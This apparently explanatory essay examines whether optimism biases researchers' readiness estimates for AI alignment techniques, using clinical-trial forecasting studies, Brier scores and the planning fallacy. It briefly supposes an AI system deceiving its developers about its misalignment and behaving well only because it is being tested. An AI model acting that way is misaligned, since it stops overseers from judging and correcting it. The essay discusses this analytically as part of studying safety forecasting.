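# Does Researcher Optimism Distort Estimates of How Close Alignment Techniques Are to Working?

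## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence often estimate how close a technique is to working, and funders, companies and governments act partly on these estimates. Suppose one of them has built a tool that flags deceptive answers from a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot), and gives it an 80% chance of working within two years. The question is whether hopeful researchers tend to overestimate such chances and gloomy researchers tend to underestimate them.

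The 80% cannot be right or wrong yet, because nobody has said what would count as working. The forecast has to specify five things. The first is the job, such as flagging lies about what the model itself has done rather than every false sentence it produces. The second is which systems it covers, which might be the small models in the researcher's lab or whatever the leading companies are selling two years from now. It also needs a standard (perhaps catching 95% of the lies while raising a false alarm on no more than 1% of honest answers), a calendar date, and a judge, preferably not the person who made the forecast. Changing any of these can make the same 80% far too low or far too high. For example, it may be too low for a tool that only has to catch half the lies of one small model, because such a tool may already exist.

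Vagueness may also affect the estimate itself. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, suggest that wishes influence a judgment less when people expect someone to check it. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, cite evidence that people grow less optimistic just before they learn how things turned out. A forecast with no date and no judge removes these checks, and this applies equally to the colleague who says that the tool will never work.

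*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines *AI alignment* as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well according to the values of some other entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An *alignment technique* is a method meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, or to show whether it does. The deception tool is meant to do the latter. *Readiness* is how close a technique is to doing a stated job, on stated systems, to a stated standard, by a stated date. A technique can be ready for a modest job while alignment as a whole remains unsolved, so a researcher can give a high readiness estimate and still be pessimistic about the larger problem without contradiction.

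### Three claims inside one number

The researcher's 80% estimate combines three claims: that the technique works in its authors' own test, that it carries over to stronger models and to situations the test left out, and that both happen in time, meaning by the stated date. That date is only useful if it falls before people come to depend on the systems in question.

To take made-up numbers, a researcher might be 95% sure that the test result is real, 70% sure that a real result will carry over, and 60% sure that a technique that does carry over will do so within two years. The probability of all three is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 40%. Someone who has just watched the tool succeed in the lab and says 80% may be answering a question closer to whether the lab result is real.

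The evidence behind each claim is different too. The test result already exists, and other people can rerun the test. Carry-over concerns models that may not exist yet. Timing concerns schedules, where a well-known error is the *planning fallacy*, which means predicting that one's own project will finish sooner than similar projects have, while knowing that they ran late. A team commits it if its last three papers each took a year longer than promised and it promises the next one for June.

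The "similar projects" are the *reference class*, the set of past cases with which a new case is compared. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that set. If ten earlier deception tools aimed at a comparable standard and three met it within two years, the base rate is 30%, and the researcher who says 80% needs to explain why this tool is different. There may well be a reason. People may also disagree about whether those ten were the right comparison, since a class of "all machine learning methods" or "all tools from this lab" could give a quite different base rate.

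### Optimism, wishes and overconfidence

In everyday speech, "they're just being optimistic" can mean at least four things, and only some of them are about temperament.

*Dispositional optimism* is a stable personal tendency to expect good outcomes in general, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. Its opposite is *dispositional pessimism*. A dispositional optimist expects an exam, a holiday and a grant application all to go well, largely regardless of the details of each. *Optimism*, a paper on the trait, distinguishes it from what a person expects of any particular situation. Jefferson and colleagues point out that a generally positive outlook need not be unrealistic, since some people's lives do go well.

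*Unrealistic optimism* is a forecast that is more favorable than the evidence or the later results justify. Jefferson and colleagues give the example of a man who puts his risk of a heart attack at 30% when actuarial tables put it at 60%. They distinguish this absolute error from a comparative one, in which people think their own prospects are better than other people's. A woman can make the comparative error without the absolute one if she rates her risk of breast cancer below that of her peers but higher than a risk calculator would. Absolute error is the kind that matters for estimates of readiness, because a researcher could rate a favorite technique above all its rivals and still underrate it.

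*Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, a study of mistaken expectations and well-being, cites estimates that about 80% of people show unrealistic optimism. But much of the older evidence is comparative, meaning that people rate their own risk against the average person's. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for statistical artifacts in the usual comparison method and found no remaining optimism. Such an artifact can arise when a small minority carries most of the risk of some misfortune, because most people are then at below-average risk and are right to say so. So it would be a mistake to assume that everybody is an optimist and that alignment researchers must therefore be optimists too.

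It is also unclear how closely the trait and the error are related. The same person may be unrealistically optimistic about one future event and pessimistic about another, and *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* concludes from this that unrealistic optimism should not count as a personality trait. *Rational Optimism*, a philosophical reply to Jefferson and colleagues, objects that a disposition to expect good things still inclines a person to form optimistic beliefs. Both points can be true, and only data can settle how much the disposition affects any given forecast.

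*Wishful thinking* is narrower than either. It means that wanting an outcome makes a person judge it more likely. In the classic experiment, participants hear what share of a deck of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, and then predict the draw. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. Because the experimenter assigns which outcome they want, the wanting must cause the difference. Ordinary observation can't show this. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win and 73% of Hoover's expected Hoover to, but what voters knew about a candidate could have led them both to prefer him and to expect him to win. Similarly, a researcher may like a technique and expect it to succeed for the same good reason.

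Wishful thinking is a popular idea, but few experiments have tested it. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) report finding only 30. Wishes strongly affected yes-or-no predictions about chance events, but the effect essentially vanished when participants gave a probability instead. Only seven experiments dealt with events that weren't pure chance, and their results were mixed. In later work with trivia questions, wishes swayed people's answers only when the two options seemed equally plausible, perhaps because people who had to guess chose the answer they liked. The trivia result is only suggestive for alignment. A forecast about a model nobody has trained yet can be close to a guess, but readiness estimates are usually probabilities, and wishes had almost no effect on probabilities in the experiments on chance events.

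These experiments deliberately exclude cases in which people can influence the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so has better odds of winning, and a researcher who badly wants a technique to work may put in the extra year that makes it work. Some of what looks like researchers' wishful thinking about their own projects could therefore be a fair estimate of how persistent they will be.

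Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had used *overconfidence* to mean overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too sure of what one believes. Here it has only the last meaning, which includes giving ranges that are too narrow, whether the truth lies above or below them. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer to a factual question, it contains the answer less than half the time. People can also be too sure of a pessimistic estimate. In one of Moore and Healy's illustrations, a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five on a ten-item quiz, but twenty of them scored above five.

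Professional economic forecasters seem to be overconfident but not especially optimistic. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) reports that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were 53% confident but correct 23% of the time, with little evidence of optimistic bias. The economist Marco Del Negro studied the same survey from 1982 to 2022, according to Axios's *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). The resulting analysis, on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, found that forecasters' stated uncertainty roughly matched the size of their errors up to a year ahead, but not beyond. The deception tool's two-year forecast is beyond that range. Forecasting inflation differs from forecasting alignment, but these results are a reason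 not to assume that every bad forecast is optimistic.

### Scoring a forecast

If the two years pass and the tool fails, the 80% forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since things with an 80% chance of happening fail to happen one time in five. Success wouldn't prove it right either. Jefferson and colleagues imagine someone who believes that a fair die has a 1 in 2 chance of landing on six. That belief is still wrong if the die lands on six. One outcome can't show whether a probability was right, so testing forecasters takes many forecasts.

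The usual yardstick is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a single forecast *p* and outcome *o*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. An 80% forecast that fails scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If it succeeds, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural bar to clear.

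If a researcher always gives techniques an 80% chance of success and a share *q* of them succeed, the researcher's average score is 0.04*q* + 0.64(1 − *q*). This is below 0.25, the score from always saying 50%, only when *q* is above 0.65. If half of the techniques succeed, the researcher averages 0.34 and would have done better to say 50% every time.

A single score doesn't separate calibration from discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the techniques to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% succeed. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. For example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, might assess ten techniques, of which five will work. Ana gives every technique 50%, while Ben gives 90% to each of the five that will work and 70% to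 each of the five that won't. Both score 0.25, even though Ana is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination. Ben discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because his forecasts average 80% and only half the techniques succeed.

A funder should much prefer Ben. A funder who knows that his estimates run high can adjust them and still use his excellent ranking, but no adjustment can produce a ranking from Ana's estimates. An optimist can therefore be badly calibrated and still know more than anyone else the funder consults.

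The Brier score also doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, because squaring removes the sign of the error. If half of a set of techniques succeed, a forecaster who always says 20% averages 0.34, the same as one who always says 80%. Telling pessimism from optimism requires comparing the average forecast with the actual success rate, which in this case shows that the first forecaster is 30 percentage points too low and the second is 30 points too high.

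### The argument under test

The worry that people misjudge their own AI systems is not new. Among the routes to catastrophe that Critch and Krueger set out in 2020 is one they call unrecognized misalignment, in which developers overestimate how well aligned their system is and deploy it anyway. The misalignment may be there at launch or appear only afterwards, and the system itself may deceive its developers about it. Critch and Krueger were describing something that could happen, with no estimate of how often it does. To get from there to a claim about temperament takes a longer argument:

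1. Researchers' forecasts for their own projects run too high.
2. Part of the excess comes from temperament, not only from selection (people pursue the projects that look best to them, and some look best by luck) or incentives (a bold promise attracts money).
3. Safety researchers differ in temperament, and this shapes their readiness judgments.
4. Alignment work resembles the projects on which the evidence for the earlier premises rests.

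Therefore a safety researcher's temperament predicts the error in that researcher's readiness estimates.

The argument sounds natural when told quickly, which is a reason to take it slowly. Each premise can hold while the next one fails.

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports that medical researchers' forecasts for their own trials were too high, but researchers with an ordinary range of temperaments could produce such a result. Moore and Healy's theory shows one way this could happen. People with imperfect information sensibly settle on an estimate between what they expected beforehand and what the new evidence suggests. If a team moves from a field where half of all methods work to one where a tenth do, its early results will be noisy, so it will still rely partly on its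 old expectations and on average guess too high, even if nobody on the team is optimistic by temperament. If the same team moves to an unexpectedly easy field, it will guess too low.

Temperament might inflate forecasts among people in general but not among safety researchers, if they all read the same test results and those results outweigh temperament. Temperament could also affect which line of research people choose. If optimists and pessimists choose different ones, their estimates might differ because they are estimating different techniques.

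How closely alignment resembles other research is a separate question. A clinical trial has a primary outcome and eventually produces results, but many claims about alignment techniques have no agreed endpoint. An AI system might also behave well because it is being tested, which a drug can't do. That would mislead an optimistic researcher and could mislead a pessimistic one too.

Even if all four premises hold, a difference between optimists' and pessimists' estimates doesn't show whose are less accurate. Suppose researchers in a cautious field typically give a technique a 30% chance of working, when 60% of techniques succeed. An optimist who says 50% is then closer to the truth than the typical researcher, and pessimism predicts larger errors. Whether optimism or pessimism predicts larger errors in alignment depends on how the techniques have fared.

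## How well clinical investigators predict their own trials

The best evidence on premise 1, that researchers' forecasts for their own projects are too high, comes from medicine. Before a clinical trial begins, its investigators usually enter it in a public register, stating the primary outcome (the main measure of whether the treatment works), the number of patients they plan to recruit and the date by which they expect to finish collecting data on that outcome. Other people can therefore check forecasts about the trial against a standard and a date set in advance.

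Benjamin and colleagues searched one such register, ClinicalTrials.gov, every month from September 2013 to April 2017 for new trials that had not yet started recruiting. They emailed a short survey to the principal investigators (the scientists in charge) of 4,443 trials, and 740 replied. They sent each survey within about six and a half months of the trial's registration, and no investigator forecast more than one trial.

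It asked for the probability of each of three events: a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome (one larger than chance would easily produce), recruitment of the full number of patients, and closure by the date in the register. A fourth question concerned severe side effects, but trials report these too inconsistently to score the forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues then checked publications, press releases and the register for the outcomes. They counted a trial as missing its target if it recruited 99 of a planned 100 patients or closed a day late. They stopped in June 2019, when about 100 trials had results. Missed closing dates show up sooner than results do, so they could check many more forecasts about timing than about results.

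| Event | Trials checked | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary outcome | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, by about 16 percentage points for results, 36 for recruitment and 59 for timing. Roughly four in five thought their trial would probably finish on time, and 86% of those trials didn't. On recruitment, more than half put their chances at 90% or higher. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* cites a joke among trialists, known as Muench's Third Law, that the number of patients promised should be divided by at least ten.

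Forecasts of results were less lopsided. About 22% of investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a positive outcome, but 15% gave it no more than a 10% chance. Forecasts of 90% or more are hard to justify for a trial designed to have 80% *power*, as is common. Such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect its investigators assume, if that effect is real, so even someone certain that the treatment works exactly as assumed should put the chance of a positive outcome at 80%.

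With only 104 trials, chance could easily move the success rate by nine or ten points in either direction. The 16-point gap is larger than that, so the excess is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Whether a simple rule does better

The investigators' score of 0.25 on results is no better than always saying 50%, and their scores on recruitment and timing are much worse. Benjamin and colleagues also tried a rule that always gives the base rate. For positive results they used 48.3%, calculated from the rates at which drugs pass from one phase of testing to the next. For recruitment they used 54.0%, the share of 8,093 trials from the same years that met their target, and for timing 27.3%, from 7,327 trials.

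The investigators didn't beat this rule on results either, and they did worse than it on recruitment (0.38 against 0.26, where lower is better) and much worse on timing (0.52 against 0.14). The rule's timing forecast required knowing only that about a quarter of trials finish on time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the investigators. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the recruitment and timing rates in December 2019, after the survey, so the investigators could not have looked them up, though they might have been able to use figures for earlier trials. The 27.3% figure probably overstates how often trials finish on time, because it covers only trials with an actual completion date and leaves out those still running late. That may partly explain why the rate for the surveyed trials was lower, at 13.4%.

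Investigators who were extremely pessimistic about recruitment or timing made better forecasts than those who gave moderate answers. This doesn't show that they had special insight, because when 87% of trials finish late, anyone who gives a 10% chance of finishing on time will score well, whether they are well informed or just habitually pessimistic.

### Knowing something and still scoring badly

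Like Ben in the earlier example, the investigators knew more about results than their score of 0.25 suggests. The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen trial that succeeded had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen trial that failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The investigators' AUC was 0.76 for results, 0.64 for recruitment and 0.55 for timing. The 95% confidence interval for timing ran from 0.47 to 0.62, which includes 0.5.

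The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The Brier score also reflects calibration, and a standard formula splits it into parts:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − gain from discrimination

Here *b* is the share of trials in which the event happened, and *b*(1 − *b*) is the score of a forecaster who knows only that share. Benjamin and colleagues report the calibration error, and subtraction gives the approximate gain.

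| Event | *b*(1 − *b*) | Calibration error | Gain from discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary outcome | 0.246 | 0.064 | about 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 0.245 | 0.150 | about 0.015 | 0.38 |
| Completion on time | 0.116 | 0.406 | about 0 | 0.52 |

The investigators' knowledge of their trials improved their score for predicting results by about 0.06, but poor calibration worsened it by about the same amount. When predicting timing, they had a large calibration error and no knowledge to offset it.

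Optimism accounts for only part of the calibration error, equal to the square of the average gap. For timing, that is 0.588², or about 0.35 out of 0.406, which is most of the error. For results, it is 0.163², or about 0.03 out of 0.064, so more than half of the error has some other source, such as people giving answers close to 0% or 100% without good reason.

These figures also bear on temperament, though nobody measured it. Each investigator made one forecast about one trial, so an AUC of 0.76 means that investigators who gave higher numbers tended to have better trials. Much of the variation in their forecasts of results therefore reflected real differences between the trials. For timing, whatever led one investigator to say 60% and another 95% had almost nothing to do with whether the trial would finish on time. Temperament is one possible explanation, and guesswork is another.

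### How far to trust the survey

Only 16.7% of the investigators replied. Benjamin and colleagues compared them with a random sample of 100 who hadn't, and found similar publication records and broadly similar trials. But the two groups may still have differed in outlook, since investigators who are optimistic about a trial may be more willing to answer questions about its prospects.

Most of the forecasts about results also remain unchecked, since only 104 of the 740 trials had a verified primary outcome. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials with favorable results were more likely to report them, in which case the true gap would be wider than 16 points. But they can't rule out that the unverified forecasts were more accurate. When they looked only at the 104 trials with all three outcomes known, the forecasts of recruitment and timing were somewhat better, perhaps because a trial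 that reports early has usually run smoothly.

The survey offered no payment for accuracy, and the answers look hasty. At least 94% of the forecasts on each question were multiples of five or other round figures, whereas very good forecasters tend to make finer distinctions. The most common forecast about results was 50%. Some investigators may have answered 50% on principle, because medical ethics allows a randomized trial only when experts as a group are uncertain which treatment is better.

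Investigators may also have given higher numbers than they privately believed, to express confidence. Their forecasts would then be too high even if they weren't optimistic. This could plausibly explain some of the gap on results. It is harder to believe for timing, because a great many investigators would have had to expect a delay and still report an 80% chance of finishing on time to academics who presumably had no say over their funding.

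### Forecasts of other people's trials

If researchers are too hopeful because the project is theirs, people with no stake in it should be less hopeful. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, suggests that they are. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to each forecast the results of five ongoing trials in their own field. The average forecast was a 34% chance of a positive result, and 40% of the trials were positive, so the specialists were if anything slightly too pessimistic.

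The investigators were still poor forecasters. Their average Brier score was 0.29, which is better than the 0.33 expected from picking percentages at random but worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Their AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25, but there was no sign that the group could tell which trials would succeed.

Jonathan Kimmelman, who worked on both studies, advised caution about the oncologists' result in The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*. He said that better incentives might have changed it and that another study had found surprisingly high skill. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023), which Kimmelman co-wrote, later reported such skill. In that study, 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukemia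 and lymphoma made 1,217 forecasts of 25 trials. A randomly chosen group first practiced on five finished trials and learned how well they had done. The practice made no clear difference to Brier scores (0.21 with it and 0.22 without), but both groups beat 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%. Their AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70, and their calibration error was only 0.01.

These specialists ranked trials about as well as the principal investigators had ranked theirs, but with a sixth of the calibration error. However, the two groups forecast different trials, and an established cancer trial may be easier to judge than a small new one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that outsiders know as much as investigators without sharing their inflated hopes. Testing that fairly would require both groups to forecast the same trials.

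*Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2020) tested forecasts of three large trials, in stroke, multiple sclerosis and the nerve disease ALS, that were within six months of closing. Seventy-one neurology experts, some of them co-investigators on the trials, predicted how patients would do on the treatment and on placebo. Their forecasts were scored with a version of the Brier score that gives partial credit for near misses, and lower scores are better. On the stroke trial, the experts' combined forecast scored 0.340, worse than the 0.185 for a noncommittal forecast that spread its bets. On the other two trials, the two forecasts scored about the same. The experts were also overconfident. They gave ranges that they were 95% certain contained the true result, but only 44% of the experts were right.

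Co-investigators and independent experts were about equally accurate, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, the study didn't show that co-investigators were more optimistic about the treatments. This counts against the idea that ownership causes the error, since ownership should have made co-investigators more optimistic, but it isn't strong evidence. The study covered only three trials, so it could have missed a real difference. A co-investigator on a large trial may also feel less attached to it than the person who designed it and raised the money. Independent experts may be hopeful too, since anyone who treats ALS would like a drug for it to work.

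Given the neurologists' result, we can't assume that principal investigators make high forecasts because they are attached to their own trials. The high forecasts might also come from enthusiasm that a whole specialty shares, or from the way people choose which trials to run. Nobody has made the same comparison for recruitment and timing, where the errors are largest.

### The effects that trial protocols assume

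A trial's protocol, the document that sets out its design, contains something that looks like another forecast. To decide how many patients they need, investigators have to assume how large the treatment's effect will be. For a simple comparison of two groups, with 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of patients in each group is about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the assumed difference between the groups, in standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary). Because *d* is squared, halving the assumed effect means recruiting four times as many patients.

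Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, compared assumed and observed effects in 50 trials that a Dutch ethics committee had approved. The median assumed effect was 0.60 and the median observed effect was 0.43. A trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60 needs 44 patients per group. If the true effect is 0.43, that trial has only about a 50% chance of detecting it, and would need 85 patients per group to reach 80%.

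Forty of the 50 Dutch trials assumed a larger effect than they found. Olivier, Struß and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials*, found the same in 82% of 263 cardiovascular trials from three leading journals. In cancer research, Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, reviewed 359 large trials by research groups sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. The effect matched the researchers' expectations in only 17% of them. Gan, You and colleagues (2012), in *Assumptions of expected benefits in randomized phase III trials*, studied 253 cancer trials from ten journals. In trials that measured the benefit as extra time, such as longer survival, the result typically fell 1.4 months short of the assumption.

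Investigators' predictions may have improved since then, though the evidence is mixed. *'Optimism bias' in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* (Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues, 2018) covers 130 trials by the US cancer groups, published between 2007 and 2017. It uses the *hazard ratio*, which is the rate of deaths or relapses under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one, so a ratio of 0.70 means a 30% lower rate. In trials without a significant benefit, the observed ratio was typically 1.32 times the assumed one. A team that assumed 0.70 would therefore have found about 0.92, a reduction of only 8%. The comparable figure for the older trials was 1.86, although it described trials with inconclusive results, a slightly different group. However, the share of trials that achieved at least the assumed effect fell from 17% to 9.8%.

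Four or five trials in every five fall short, but this is weaker evidence of optimism than the survey of principal investigators, because the number in a protocol may not be what anyone expects to happen.

A trial's assumed effect is the effect investigators expect if the treatment works. Suppose that four treatments in ten work exactly as well as their protocols assume and the other six do nothing. Nearly all of the ineffective treatments will fall short of the assumed effect. So will about half of the effective ones, because chance pushes a measured effect above or below the true one about equally often. Investigators will then have "overestimated" the effect in about eight trials in ten, even if they all knew that their treatment had only a 40% chance of working. If two treatments in ten work, they will have overestimated it in about nine trials in ten. That is close to what Zakeri and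 colleagues found, with 21.5% of their trials showing a significant benefit and 9.8% achieving the assumed effect.

The choice of trials can even reverse the result. *Magnitude of effect and sample size justification* examined only successful trials, those that led to US approval of cancer drugs, and found that most of the approvals for solid tumors rested on effects larger than the investigators had assumed.

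The assumed effect may also be a goal rather than a prediction. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) says that it should be a difference that patients, doctors or others consider "realistic or important", and an investigator may design a trial to detect the smallest benefit worth having. This probably explains only a few cases, since investigators gave that reason in just 18 of the 263 trials that Olivier and colleagues examined.

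A more damaging reply is that investigators work backwards from the number of patients they can recruit. A hospital team that can recruit only 88 people may write down an effect of 0.60 because that is the smallest effect 88 people can reliably detect. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that a large assumed effect might come from realism about recruitment rather than excessive hope for the treatment, and Olivier and colleagues list money and feasibility among the possible causes. Investigators also seldom have to defend the number. Nearly two-thirds of the protocols that Zakeri and colleagues read gave no rationale for it, and the Dutch ethics committee asked for a justification in only three of its 50 cases.

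Consistent with this reply, designers of the cardiovascular trials also tended to overestimate how many patients in the comparison group would have a heart attack, stroke or other event being counted (a median of 11% expected against 9% observed). This error is pessimistic about patients, but it conveniently reduces the number of people a trial needs, as does optimism about the drug. Olivier and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation, which is that older data overstate the risk because care improves and trials often exclude the sickest patients.

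The survey of principal investigators gives some support to both sides. Investigators who fully believed their protocols would have put the chance of a positive result at around 80%, but the average answer was about 60%, so they seem to be less confident than their protocols imply. However, they were too optimistic about recruiting enough participants even for smaller trials, putting their chance at 79% when 43% succeeded. This suggests that they hadn't made their trials smaller out of realism about recruitment.

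### What this means for premise 1

The medical evidence supports Premise 1 well for schedules and recruitment, where a low response rate or a few boastful answers can't easily explain such large errors. The evidence is weaker for scientific results, because it consists mainly of 104 trials and a gap of 16 points, and the inflated effects in protocols are only ambiguous support. The medical evidence therefore gives more reason to distrust the date in a readiness estimate than the claim that the technique will carry over.

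None of these studies measured investigators' temperament or tested whether the more optimistic ones made larger errors. If nearly all investigators misjudge a schedule by the same 59 points, the average forecast is far too high, but temperament does not predict who is most wrong.

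## Why research projects finish later than planned

Clinical investigators made their worst forecasts about dates, and people in many other lines of work make the same mistake. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named it the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department that became a journal article in 1979. They wrote that scientists and writers are "notoriously prone" to underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. They gave no figures for scientists, but they cited a study of engineers who underestimated repair times at power stations.

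People underestimate how long their work will take even when they know their earlier work ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) describe academics who take home a briefcase full of work on Fridays and intend to finish all of it, though they have never got past the first job or two. Students in a class they surveyed said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected.

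### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people take the *inside view* of a project, estimating how long each step of the plan should take. People who take the *outside view* start with how long similar projects took. Someone building a tool to detect deceptive answers takes the inside view by allowing four months to collect examples of lies, four to train the detector and so on. To take the outside view, they would look up how long the lab's last few tools took from first proposal to finished test.

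The inside view uses real knowledge that every project needs, but a plan lists what has to happen and usually leaves out what might get in the way. It is hard to schedule for a computer failure or a colleague's resignation when neither is likely. The outside view includes such events without anyone having to think of them, because they have already delayed earlier projects.

Knowing a project well can make people more likely to underestimate how long it will take. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, makes it look unique, so that other cases seem irrelevant. The person who knows most about a technique may therefore be the least inclined to compare it with other techniques.

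Some projects really are unlike earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting when a cure for leukemia would be found, for which they thought there was little or no relevant record. Forecasts about controlling a kind of system that nobody has built yet may be similar, though forecasts about a deception tool for today's models can draw on earlier tools.

### What happened when students made forecasts

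Buehler and colleagues tested the idea in five studies of university students. In one, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would hand it in. Each student gave a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the students handed in their theses.

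| Forecast | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

More than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages also understate how late the students were, because they cover only the 33 who finished. The other four still hadn't handed in a thesis two semesters later.

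Students who expected to take longer still tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and actual times (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). A supervisor could have used the forecasts to guess which theses would be finished first, but not when. The clinical investigators' forecasts were barely useful even for ranking projects, perhaps because they covered years of work that hadn't begun, while the students were a few weeks from finishing.

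The students' worst-case forecasts were less biased than their best estimates but no more accurate. The best estimates missed by an average of 22.6 days in either direction, and the worst-case forecasts by 23.2. Asking for pessimism made some students far too pessimistic while others were still far too optimistic, so their errors partly canceled when averaged to measure bias.

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of schoolwork. In the 67 audible recordings, about 71% of a typical student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, and 3% were about problems that might come up. Another 7% were about past projects, nearly all of them successes. Past problems made up only 1%. On average, the students were 84% sure they would finish by the date they gave, but 44% of them did.

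It is unclear from this study whether the students were late because they ignored the past. Those who mentioned past projects were not clearly more likely to finish on time, but so few mentioned them that the study had little chance of detecting a difference. To test the idea more directly, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in either one or two weeks. The computer secretly logged when they finished. A control group only forecast when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group recalled this too, but also had to work out what date it implied for the new assignment and describe a plausible way they might finish that late.

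The control group expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recalling the past made almost no difference, as the second group expected 5.3 days and took 6.3. Only the students who had to connect the past with the present assignment were right on average, forecasting 7.0 days and taking 7.0. Their individual forecasts were still off by an average of 1.9 days, about the same as the control group's 1.8.

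Even a person's own recent work can be the wrong reference class. These students remembered typically finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment three to five days before it, so relying on their record alone would also have given them a poor estimate.

### Forecasts by people who aren't doing the work

If inside knowledge causes the error, people without that knowledge should make the error less often. Buehler and colleagues paired each student in the control group with three observers. Each observer saw the student's deadline and forecast, plus the student's plans, record of past assignments, or both.

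The students expected the work to take 5.5 days and the observers expected 8.5. It took 6.8, so the students were too optimistic and the observers too pessimistic. The observers' forecasts missed by 2.7 days on average and the students' by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with only 2% of the students. But observers who saw only the plans also gave late dates (8.0 days on average), so the past record wasn't the only reason for their caution.

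This is better evidence that ownership matters than anything in the medical studies, where co-investigators and independent experts forecast about equally well. But it comes from a one-hour assignment, and it gives no reason to trust outsiders' estimates over insiders'. A skeptical colleague who says the deception tool will take four years could be as wrong as the researcher who says two.

None of this requires an optimistic temperament. Buehler and colleagues deliberately studied habits of thought that most people share and left out personality. They describe the planning fallacy as a fairly pessimistic view of one's projects in general combined with an optimistic view of the next one. Someone pessimistic by temperament could easily hold both views. So ordinary planning, like selection and incentives, could explain some of the excess hope that premise 2 attributes to temperament.

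### How unlikely delays add up

Kahneman and Tversky also gave a mathematical reason why a plan's completion date can be too optimistic even when each step is reasonable. A building can open late because materials don't arrive, workers strike or the weather turns bad. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high.

Suppose that the deception tool has six stages of four months each, which gives the two-year date:

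1. collect examples of lies
2. get access to a suitable model
3. train the detector
4. test it
5. repeat the test on a stronger model
6. have another lab check the result

Suppose also that each stage has a 90% chance of finishing on time. These probabilities are only illustrative. If the stages are independent, meaning that a delay in one makes a delay in another neither more nor less likely, and the team can't make up lost time, the chance that the whole project finishes on time is

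0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Even a researcher who is rightly confident that each stage will finish on time should therefore put the chance of the whole project finishing on time near 50%. Someone who says 90% for the whole project is giving the probability for a single stage.

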